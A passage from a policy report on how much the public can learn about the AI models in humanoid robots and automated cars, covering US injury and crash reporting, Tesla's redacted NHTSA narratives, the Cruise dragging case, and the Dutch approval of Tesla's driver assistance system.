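1X, which makes the NEO home robot, is unusually open about remote operation. Salvador reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule a remote expert for harder chores. If NEO hurts someone, the cause could be the model, the remote expert or the handover between them. An investigator would need a record of whether the model or the expert was in control.

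Tesla was less open in October 2024, when its Optimus robots mingled with guests at a company event. Remote staff helped control the robots. Guests learned this by asking the robots, and the public learned it from press reports. Hull (2025), in *Tesla sues ex-Optimus engineer alleging theft of robotic trade secrets*, calls the programme "highly secretive". Tesla's statement that Optimus shares a vision encoder with its cars is one of the few clues to the robot's design.

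Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries bins for customers such as Toyota and Schaeffler. In 2025 the company described a balance and movement network for Digit with fewer than a million parameters. Its co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that upcoming versions would be able to work alongside people (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*), which suggests that current ones mostly work apart from them. Agility joined the Nasdaq in November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*), so it now has to file regular reports with the US securities regulator. Those reports cover what matters to investors, which can include a major lawsuit, but a company can describe its business risks without naming the kind of network in its robots.

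Amazon has published some of the best evidence from a working site. A 2025 paper by its engineers describes a robot that pushes items into crowded fabric shelves, and reports over 500,000 placements in a fulfilment centre. Amazon also uses a model called DeepFleet to coordinate the robots that drive around its warehouses. Its technical paper compares four designs, so a reader can't assume that a particular warehouse uses any one of them.

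Google and Physical Intelligence supply models for other companies' robots. Google's 2025 report on Gemini Robotics describes a model that runs mostly in a data centre, with a smaller part on the robot, so it matters what the robot does when the connection drops. Google later released a version that runs entirely on the robot. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model for unfamiliar homes, and the company has released the model's weights. Developers usually train such a model further for their own robot, so the public weights may differ from the ones in use.

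Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells many of its humanoid robots to laboratories that install their own software. It has also released open models, but a buyer may never run them. Security researchers who examined Unitree's G1 robot in 2025 found that it sent status data to remote servers every five minutes.

In the table, "unclear" means that the accounts above don't settle the point.

| Developer | Is the published model the one in use? | Is remote operation disclosed? |
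|---|---|---|
| Figure | Yes for Helix 02 at BMW, by Figure's account | Figure calls its Helix 02 videos autonomous; unclear for BMW |
| 1X | Unclear | Yes, owners schedule it |
| Tesla (Optimus) | No detailed model published | Not clearly at the 2024 event |
| Agility | Movement network only, by Agility's account | Unclear |
| Amazon | Yes for the shelf-stocking robot; unclear for DeepFleet | Unclear |
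| Unitree | Depends on the buyer | Depends on the buyer |
| Google | Depends on the robot's maker | Depends on the robot's maker |
| Physical Intelligence | Depends on the robot's maker | Depends on the robot's maker |

Pavement delivery robots are a simpler case for remote operation, since Starship and Serve Robotics both tell the public that remote staff can take over. But a pedestrian bumped by one of these robots has no way to know whether a person or a model was steering it.

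### What an injury makes public in the United States

If a humanoid robot injures a warehouse worker, the employer must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, within 24 hours if the injury leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye, and within eight hours if the worker dies. OSHA publishes the severe injury reports as a spreadsheet, with the employer, date, place, type of injury and a short narrative. The spreadsheet has no column for the robot's manufacturer, its software version or whether it was acting autonomously, and although the narrative may include these details, nothing requires it to.

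If the worker goes home from the emergency room the same day, the employer only has to enter the injury in its own log. Larger employers in certain industries send their logs to OSHA, which publishes much of the data, but the logs again have no field for software.

The spreadsheet also leaves out most workplaces in states that run their own safety programmes. South Carolina is one such state, so an injury caused by the Figure 03 at BMW's plant there would normally be missing. California and Oregon, the home states of Figure and Agility, also run their own programmes.

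In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in these records between 2015 and 2022. They could distinguish fixed robots, which mostly injured fingers, heads and torsos, from mobile ones, which mostly injured legs and feet. But the records have no field for whether a robot was running a learned model or repeating a programmed movement.

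Home robots fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). A company must notify the CPSC within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The law generally forbids the agency to release the notice, with exceptions such as when the company consents or agrees to a remedy, so the public usually learns of the defect through a recall.

Anyone can also report an injury on the CPSC's website SaferProducts.gov. The agency sends the report to the manufacturer, which can comment or object. The agency normally publishes the report within a few weeks. The form has fields for brand, model and serial number, but "model" means the product, such as NEO, not the network inside it. The owner would have to add the software version to the description, and may not know it if the robot updated itself.

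Unlike NHTSA's crash order for cars, none of these forms has a field for the software version. (Surgical robots are an exception to all this, because they come under medical device reporting.)

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, will require manufacturers to write down much of this information from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It will cover humanoid robots sold to European factories, such as AEON, which BMW Group has been testing in Leipzig with its partner Hexagon.

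Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must compile a technical file with a risk assessment, drawings and test results. If an autonomous machine relies on sensor data for safety-related operations, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's "general characteristics, capabilities and limitations" and its data, development, testing and validation. A thorough description would cover most of the architecture and much of the evaluation.

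The regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale to remain available for five years. For safety software with "self-evolving behaviour", the machine must record data on its safety decisions and keep it for a year. After an injury, these records could show which version was running and what it did.

The regulation gives outsiders no right to see any of the manufacturer's file. The manufacturer keeps it for at least ten years so that national authorities can inspect it, and they can demand the code or logic of safety software if they give reasons. The buyer receives a declaration that the machine complies and instructions that include warnings about remaining risks, but neither document has to identify the kind of model.

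Manufacturers can usually assess their own machines, but an independent body must take part in the assessment when a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. Suppose a learned model decides how a robot folds towels, while a conventional laser scanner stops the arm when someone approaches. The model performs no safety function, so the robot could avoid the independent assessment. If the model also decides when to stop for people, the requirement may apply, though lawyers can argue over whether a network that stops learning once it leaves the factory is "self-evolving". The EU's AI Act may also apply to such machines.

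### The whistleblower lawsuit against Figure

Information about tests near people has reached the public through a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He accuses Figure of dismissing his concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reported that he had warned Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, about the robots' strength, and that Figure fired him in September, days after what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints".

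The complaint describes the kind of test missing from the Helix posts. According to Kalil in *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, Gruendel alleges that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a human skull. Gruendel also alleges that Figure dropped a project to certify its emergency stop, removed a safety feature because of how it looked, let staff work near robots without barriers, and showed investors a safety plan that it later "gutted".

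A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, called the claims "falsehoods" and said Figure would fight them in court, according to the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial.

The allegations are specific enough to check, since force tests produce measurements and certification projects produce documents. But Figure holds most of that material, and a complaint gives only one side's account. The allegation about skull fractures also concerns the strength of the Figure 02's body, so an outsider could not learn from it how often Helix makes a robot hit someone. When these reports were published in November 2025, the case consisted of a complaint and a denial, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

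## What US crash reports show and leave out

When a car crashes badly in the United States with its driving automation on, the manufacturer often has to tell NHTSA which version of the system the car was running. No other routine US filing comes as close to recording what was in control when someone got hurt. NHTSA requires these reports under its Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names, and in May 2026 there were 106, including Ford, Mobileye and comma.ai.

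### One crash, from the road to the public file

On the afternoon of 20 May 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a street in Clute, Texas, broke through a park fence, hit a disused swimming pool complex and caught fire. The 23-year-old driver died. Police said they initially believed he had suffered a medical episode. Neither the police nor the local press mentioned driver assistance, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*, an article on the electric vehicle news site Electrek.

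A company must report a crash involving Level 2 driver assistance if it happened on a public road and the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The crash must also have involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an automated driving system, a crash also qualifies if a vehicle was towed away. The company has five calendar days to report after receiving notice, which NHTSA defines as information from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it.

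Companies report less serious ADS crashes by the 15th of the following month. These are crashes with more than $1,000 of expected damage, and smaller ones in which the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies don't have to report Level 2 crashes of this kind.

Until June 2025, companies had to report a death within one day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this deadline forced companies to keep staff on call on weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. The June 2025 amendment also stopped requiring companies with nothing to report to confirm this every month. A month without reports can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to file.

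The form covers the vehicle, the place, the road, the speed, the injuries and what data the company holds. It has a field for the automation version but none for the type of model, the sensors or any independent safety check. Even the version field may reveal little. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the public data, the earlier form had separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions. The amended order describes a single field for a name, "such as a trade name or other designator". Tesla has used one such name, Full Self-Driving, for both its older modular software and its end-to-end network.

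The company can claim three answers as confidential business information: the version, whether the car was within its ODD, and the narrative (a written account of the crash). For the version and the ODD, it ticks a box and the website hides the whole answer. For the narrative, it must bracket the specific words it wants to withhold. It must also email NHTSA's lawyers a letter supporting the claim, a certificate, and both versions of the report.

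NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow, but it redacts the text they claim before deciding whether the claim is valid. The data guide warns that a redaction shows only that the company has made a claim. A company can therefore mark an entire narrative as confidential, and the public will see none of it unless NHTSA rejects the claim or the company withdraws it.

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets once a month. In the releases up to June 2025, each spreadsheet included reports received up to about a month before its release. On that schedule, a report filed five days after the Clute crash would have become public in mid-July. The public version leaves out the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, because they could help someone identify the people involved.

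| Question | Police and local press | Public federal record |
|---|---|---|
| Was driver assistance on? | No mention | "Verified Engaged" |
| How fast was the car going? | No figure | 104 mph |
| What happened? | The car left the road, possibly after a medical episode | A death; Tesla redacted the narrative |
| Which version was running? | No mention | Tesla redacted the answer |
| Was the car within its ODD? | No mention | Tesla redacted the answer |
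| What kind of model was it? | No mention | No field on the form |

The order's definition of "Verified Engaged" covers any engagement in the 30 seconds before impact, and even a failed attempt to switch the system on. The label therefore does not necessarily mean that the software was driving at the moment of impact. At 104 mph, a car travels about 1.4 kilometres in 30 seconds.

Electrek gives several explanations that fit the record. The system may have contributed to the crash, the reported speed may be wrong, or the driver may have pressed the accelerator during a medical emergency while the system was on. Electrek thinks the speed suggests the driver was accelerating, because Tesla's software doesn't normally drive that fast on a residential street. A narrative of the crash could have ruled out some of these.

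### What the robotaxi narratives added

Waymo's crash narratives usually give the location, what each vehicle was doing, the points of contact and any injuries. For most of a year, Tesla's reports on its Robotaxi cars in Austin had only a redaction notice in the narrative field. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* describes Tesla as the only ADS operator that withheld every narrative in full. Torque News counted 697 Waymo incidents with explanations and 18 Tesla incidents without any.

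In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of its old reports without the confidentiality claims. The narratives cover 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car. In six of them, other road users, including a city bus and a pedicab, ran into a stationary Tesla. In another, an SUV hit a Tesla from behind as the Tesla moved forward at 2 mph, and the safety monitor later went for medical treatment. Electrek, which had often criticised the redactions, concluded that other drivers had caused many of the crashes.

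In two of the crashes, a person was driving the car remotely. In July 2025 a car stopped at the side of a street and didn't move on, so the safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control and drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. With the narratives redacted, a reader would probably have assumed that the software drove into a fixed object in both crashes.

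The software was driving in six other crashes in which the car touched something stationary. The objects in five of them were a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electricity pole, a parked tow truck and a kerb. In the sixth, a car with a punctured tyre touched a kerb as it slowed to pull over. Electrek suspects that radar or ultrasonic sensors could have helped. Readers can't tell from the narratives, because Tesla doesn't say whether the software had detected the objects. Another sensor might have detected the chain if the software missed it, but might have made no difference if the software detected the hitch and misjudged the gap.

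Waymo's narratives have the same weakness, since they describe how the vehicles moved but include little about what the software detected or predicted. Waymo did link its school bus incidents to a change in prediction, but in a recall report. An outsider can learn from a full narrative who or what was driving, but rarely why the model made a mistake.

### Matching redacted reports to known deaths

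Tesla's May release covered only its robotaxis. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla still redacts nearly all its crash reports on driver assistance in customers' cars, removing the narrative, the version and the answer on whether the system was within its operational design domain (ODD). It withholds 99.9% of the narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none.

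Electrek has tried to identify the crashes in these reports. The public file still gives each crash's city, month, vehicle, road type, speed and UTC time. Electrek's journalists convert the time to local time, search the local news for a fatal crash that matches, and check that no other crash in that city and month also matches.

In Moraine, Ohio, a vehicle killed a 55-year-old motorcyclist at an intersection. Reporters called it a sedan and did not identify it as a Tesla. Tesla reported that a fatal Model X crash happened in Moraine at 00:09 UTC, which is 8:09 p.m. local time. Police put the motorcycle crash at about 8:15 p.m., and Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in Moraine that month.

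By 15 October 2026, Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes. In both Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, another vehicle hit a Model 3 from behind after it had stopped in a live traffic lane. Florida state troopers said they couldn't explain why the car was there. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) points out that Tesla redacted the reasons. The software might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or it might have stopped as designed because the driver no longer responded to warnings. These explanations have very different implications for safety. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further matches from an ongoing investigation.

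The matching looks sound, because the time, place, vehicle and death would rarely all agree by chance. Electrek's conclusions about the software are less certain. It infers that Full Self-Driving was on in two of the nine crashes because one car was turning at an intersection and the other went through a stop sign. This is plausible, but only the version field could confirm it. Because "engaged" is defined broadly, the driver may also have taken over before impact. Electrek describes the system as "reported engaged" in the Pattonsburg, Missouri, crash, which is weaker than the "verified engaged" it uses for the other eight.

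Some of Electrek's background claims also fit poorly with NHTSA's documents. Electrek says that a crash involving driver assistance must be reported if a vehicle is towed away, but since June 2025 this rule has applied only to automated driving systems. It also says that Tesla's nearly 4,000 crashes make up about 85% of the industry's reports, which implies an industry total of roughly 4,700 crashes since 2021. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates 3,704 driver assistance reports a year and calls this consistent with recent numbers. Both figures could be right if reporting has risen steeply, or if the two counts treat repeated reports on the same crash differently.

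NHTSA doesn't have to do this matching, since it receives the full narratives. In its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA analysed 510 incidents that Tesla reported under the order between August 2022 and August 2023. It relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, along with video and data logs for some of the crashes. The agency could look for patterns across hundreds of accounts that outsiders couldn't read.

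### Crashes that companies miss or describe incompletely

A company has to report only the crashes it learns about. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, contacted the company. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it hadn't designed that data link to send crash information.

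Comparing companies by their number of reports is risky. A carmaker whose cars automatically send crash data will file more reports than one that learns of crashes through lawsuits, even if both companies' cars crash equally often. Tesla's large share of the reports may partly reflect better data collection as well as heavy use of its software.

Automatic collection has gaps too. According to a letter on Senator Markey's website, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, so a company may miss the worst crashes. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of whether Tesla was filing its reports on time, involving about 2.6 million vehicles (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla had filed many reports months after the crashes, and blamed a fault in its data collection that it said it had fixed.

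A company can also report a crash on time but leave out the most important part. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

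California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but hadn't pointed out the dragging.

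Engineers working for Cruise found that the car pulled over, when it should have stayed where it was, because its software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to correct how they responded after a collision. Someone who had read only Cruise's first crash reports wouldn't have known that the car had moved again, and so would have had no reason to ask how the software classified collisions.

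NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million in 2024, about 1% of that maximum. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. The DMV did Cruise far more damage by suspending its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. NHTSA has no comparable permit to suspend, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles.

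### California's own reports

California requires companies to get a permit before they test or deploy automated vehicles, which lets the state attach reporting duties to the permit. Under its long-standing testing rules, a company had ten days to report any collision that caused injury or property damage, and the DMV posted the reports online, including a description of each crash. Companies also filed annual reports on their test mileage and on "disengagements", when the software or the safety driver ended automated driving.

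Disengagement counts were a poor measure of safety. A company could lower its count by testing on easy roads or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. The DMV adopted revised rules in April 2026. In its 2025 drafts, it had proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports on system failures, vehicles that get stuck on the road, and hard braking. These events reveal more about how a car behaves, and some of them, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine for ten minutes, would never appear in the federal data because nothing collides.

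Since July 2026, a separate California law has allowed police to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV. These notices depend less on the company's own account because they come from a police officer who saw what happened. But like the federal form, they don't include the kind of model in the car.

### What NHTSA declined to change

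In spring 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on its plan to continue the order for three more years. It received fourteen, and in May it decided to keep the order as it was.

Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect the total mileage of each company's fleet. NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning tool for finding defects and isn't meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can also ask for mileage when it investigates. Leaving out mileage makes sense for the agency, because one alarming report may justify an investigation. But an outsider who reads about Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how far the cars drove.

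NHTSA also rejected independent verification of the reports. It wants them while the evidence is fresh and said that checking them first would cause delay. It also said that it already compares them with police reports, news coverage and complaints. Early reports do need to be quick, but NHTSA could publish them first and mark them as verified later. Investigators who doubt a company's account can ask it for video, but outsiders have no such right and may see only the unverified narrative.

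The transport departments of Virginia and Texas, among others, raised concerns about the published data. NHTSA answered that federal law forbids it from sharing confidential business information or personal details with third parties, including state governments. Texas officials therefore see the same redactions in the Clute report as any journalist, and would have to get Tesla's account some other way. NHTSA said it would keep reviewing what it could release and consider ways to make the data easier to use.

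Consumer Reports supported the order and accepted that some technical details might deserve protection, but argued that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to treat the details of a crash on a public road as confidential. It also wanted to require any company technically able to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance to identify and report crashes. NHTSA replied that "notice" already includes information from any source. That doesn't solve the problem in the Ford cases, where Ford had received no information about the crashes because it hadn't set up its systems to collect it.

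The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' main trade group, asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, arguing that the driver remains in control and that the agency has other sources of data on defects. It said that companies have to review every crash they hear about to decide whether it is reportable, and that Level 2 steering assistance was available in about half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. It also asked NHTSA to shorten the engagement window from 30 seconds to five, as in UN Regulation No 171.

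NHTSA refused both changes. It said that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations, and that 30 seconds allows for the time needed to hand over control and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. A five-second window would miss a crash in which the software steered a car into danger, the driver took over and the impact came six seconds later. The Alliance's point about workload is stronger, since the number of cars with these systems keeps growing. But dropping Level 2 would remove every crash in Electrek's investigation from the federal data.

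The Alliance also argued that the data have limited use because they don't account for the number of vehicles or miles driven. Collecting mileage would help fix that. The Alliance said it would support a national data collection for automated driving systems if states and cities could no longer require separate reports. NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. If a national rule blocked California's reports without adding similar information to the federal form, outsiders would lose data on stuck vehicles and hard braking.

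NHTSA plans to turn the order, which runs until April 2028, into a permanent regulation. The Alliance also says regulation is the proper way to impose reporting on this scale. As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears not to have proposed a rule. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, but that seems to be a separate project. A formal proposal to make the order permanent would give outsiders a chance to ask for a model-type field and to challenge the three confidentiality exceptions.

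## European vehicle approval and the EU AI Act

Type approval gives European authorities much of the information that the US crash form has no field for, but almost none of it becomes public. In 2026 the Dutch authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving and then declined to publish the tests behind its decision.

### What a manufacturer files for driver assistance

Under UN Regulation No 171, the manufacturer of a Level 2 system applies to one country's authority for approval. The manufacturer's documentation package describes the system's design and boundaries and includes a "safety concept" that explains how the car stays safe when something fails. The manufacturer can keep its most sensitive analysis on its own premises as long as the authority can inspect it there. An outsider is unlikely to get that analysis through a public records request, because such requests normally cover only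 documents that an authority holds.

The authority next audits the company's safety management, meaning how the company finds hazards, controls software changes and learns from incidents. The authority, or a testing body it appoints, also tests the car on a track and on public roads. The regulation sets requirements by function, such as warning an inattentive driver, so an end-to-end network and a modular system must meet the same requirements.

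After approval, the manufacturer has to keep reporting. Tesla, for instance, must tell the Dutch authority about safety-critical incidents and file a performance report at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026).

Drivers get a manual and free information in non-technical language about what the system can and can't do, but these don't have to include test results or the kind of AI model used.

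### What changes when the car drives itself

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis and driverless shuttles. The EU initially limited approvals to small production runs. The manufacturer describes the operational design domain and the safety concept, and the approval authority checks them against a set of traffic scenarios, including failures and emergencies. Since nobody can stage every scenario on a track, the manufacturer may use simulation, but it must show that the simulation matches reality well enough to count as evidence. The authority also audits safety management and runs its own tests. Once vehicles are in use, the manufacturer reports every year and within a month of a serious incident.

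UN Regulation No 157 has covered Level 3 lane keeping since 2021. A newer UN regulation for automated driving systems is not yet in force, and countries can object to it until 30 January 2027.

| What the manufacturer supplies or undergoes | Who sees it | What the rules give the public |
|---|---|---|
| Design documentation and safety concept | Approval authority and its testing body | Nothing |
| Most sensitive analysis | The authority's inspectors, at the manufacturer's premises | Nothing |
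| Safety management audit | Approval authority | Nothing |
| Track and road tests | Approval authority; other EU authorities can get the reports | Nothing |
| Reports after approval | Approval authority | Nothing, though an authority may publish totals |
| Information for drivers | Anyone | Instructions and limits of use |

### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's system

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026, after about 18 months of testing. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) explains that the system did not fully comply with Regulation No 171. EU rules allowed hands-free driving only on motorways, and Tesla wanted it in cities too. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which lets an authority exempt new technology from existing rules if it is at least as safe as those rules require. Such an approval applies only in the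 authority's own country until the member states vote, although other countries can choose to recognise it. Ford had used the same article for BlueCruise.

An exemption makes the authority's evidence more important to outsiders. In an ordinary approval, anyone can read the regulation to find out what the car had to do. Under Article 39, RDW's judgement of equivalent safety replaces some of the regulation's requirements, and outsiders can't assess that judgement without knowing how RDW reached it.

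In April, RDW announced that Tesla's system was "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June it was making the weaker claim that the system was "at least as safe". Both times, it said this was because the car monitors its driver strictly and continuously. It published no data to support either claim.

On 15 June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety statistics. The next day Habtamu de Hoop, an opposition MP, questioned the infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, in the Dutch parliament. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* record, Karremans agreed that Tesla's figures were open to question but said RDW had not based its assessment on them. De Hoop asked whether anyone had independently verified RDW's research. Karremans answered yes, because RDW had done it independently, which addresses RDW's independence from Tesla but not whether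 anyone else had checked RDW's work.

The ministry had RDW's assessment on file. De Hoop asked Karremans to share it with parliament, then asked for just the parts that were not commercially sensitive. Karremans said he would see what he could share but promised nothing. He also refused to consult the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, because he did not want to make the process political.

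RDW then published *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Alvarez (2026) reported this under the title *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*. RDW's explanation does include more than any law required. RDW says it carried out over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and extreme weather. It used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe, and compared test vehicles with recent Teslas without the system. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

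These figures describe how much testing took place, but not what the car had to do to pass, how often it failed, how often a driver had to intervene, or which software version RDW tested. RDW confirmed that it had relied partly on Tesla's data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026), but it is unclear how much of the evidence came from Tesla. At 100 kilometres an hour, 3,000 hours of driving covers 300,000 kilometres, so most of the 1.8 million kilometres probably came from Tesla's own test cars.

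RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands, or about 600 kilometres per car, "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't define "relevant" or say whether the system was on the whole time. Roughly one person dies per 200 million kilometres driven on Dutch roads, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would most likely have involved no deaths either. The reports that Tesla now has to file may be more useful evidence. RDW now requires them monthly instead of yearly, but it has not published them.

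### Why RDW keeps the tests secret

Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*, published by Reuters in August 2026, draws on emails that Reuters obtained through a public records request. In April 2025 a Tesla employee wanted RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and asked how RDW would keep it from the public. The employee wrote that Tesla could not provide more information "until this matter is clarified". RDW replied that public records law shouldn't be a problem, since manufacturers can always ask for an exemption.

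RDW told Reuters that it had not withheld anything at Tesla's request and makes its own decisions about trade secrets. It said that it is obliged to protect manufacturer-specific information, and that releasing details of its evaluation would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. But it did not explain how its test methods or conclusions about performance could reveal such secrets.

The reason for confidentiality is much stronger for some documents than for others. A design file could help a competitor copy the system. A table of how often the car stopped for pedestrians might embarrass Tesla, but it would reveal little about how the network works.

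There is also a practical argument for RDW's approach, because a company that fears publication may hand over less information. Tesla's email reads like a threat to do that. But Tesla could not sell the feature in the Netherlands without approval, so RDW could have demanded the information without promising to keep all of it secret.

Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, said of the test details: "I don't see any reason why that couldn't be public." Frank Mutze of ETSC said it was not good enough that the public had to trust that the authorities had "done their homework". RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, had told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," as quoted in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*.

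Regulators in six other European countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, also cited trade secrets when they refused to release data on FSD's tests or performance. Norway's road authority did say that Tesla's public statistics made the system look safer than the Dutch data did. Outsiders therefore know that less favorable figures exist, but not what they are.

An annex to *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), ETSC's letter to the European Commission, lists nine questions that ETSC had already put to RDW. Some called for substantial evidence, for example on how hands-free driving affects a driver's reaction time. Others needed only a sentence or two, such as whether RDW had tested the system in other EU countries, whether the system was allowed at night, and whether RDW had tested it in the dark. ETSC did not ask for source code,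 trained weights or the structure of the network in any of them. In June, ETSC wrote to transport ministers that there was still no public evidence that the system improved safety without adding new risks.

RDW says the European and US versions of Tesla's system are not comparable because their software and functions differ. If so, outsiders can't rely on US crash records to judge Teslas in Europe, and RDW's tests are among the few sources that could replace them.

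A later Reuters investigation, published in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), reported that Tesla repeatedly tried to make RDW's examination less intensive and pushed, with some success, to set its terms and methods. RDW staff often wrote back about "shared" or "mutual" objectives, and five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation who read the emails were concerned about RDW's impartiality. RDW answered that contact with a manufacturer is routine during an assessment and does not compromise its independence. That may well be right, since an authority can't test a complicated system without talking to its developer. Publishing the methods would let other experts judge whether Tesla's influence had weakened them.

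### The vote on EU-wide approval

The approval can extend to the whole EU only if at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, vote in favour in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. The committee meets in private, and ETSC points out that outside organisations have no formal opportunity to ask questions or comment. A vote in favour would also affect other manufacturers, because Article 40 of the same law would then require the Commission to start adapting the general rules, in this case by proposing changes to Regulation No 171.

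Claims Journal reports that regulators in other countries have relied heavily on the Dutch work. A mistake in RDW's assessment could therefore spread to a dozen countries, and nobody outside the authorities would be able to spot it. Once the system was on the road, some outside groups ran their own tests. ETSC (2026) reports that the Danish motoring association FDM found what it called a serious error in the system's behaviour. A Belgian safety group found that the system often misread speed limits.

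France and Sweden were also concerned about speed. Tesla's original version let drivers set the car to exceed the posted limit by up to 50%, or 75 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone. Under pressure from several countries, Tesla cut this to 10%. It also tightened driver monitoring, required hands on the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour, and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The public could read about these changes, since they affect what drivers see and do, but still had no test results for either version.

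The committee discussed the system in October but did not vote. *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the discussion lasted 25 minutes. The Commission then postponed the next meeting to 15 December 2026, when a vote is possible. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that France's transport minister said on 4 December that France would vote yes. By then France had asked Tesla for enhanced monitoring on French roads. According to Jakobi, the existing national approvals lapse after six months if the proposal fails.

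### What the AI Act makes public

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to covering what a rider might ask about the model. It places three documentation duties on companies that supply "high-risk" systems.

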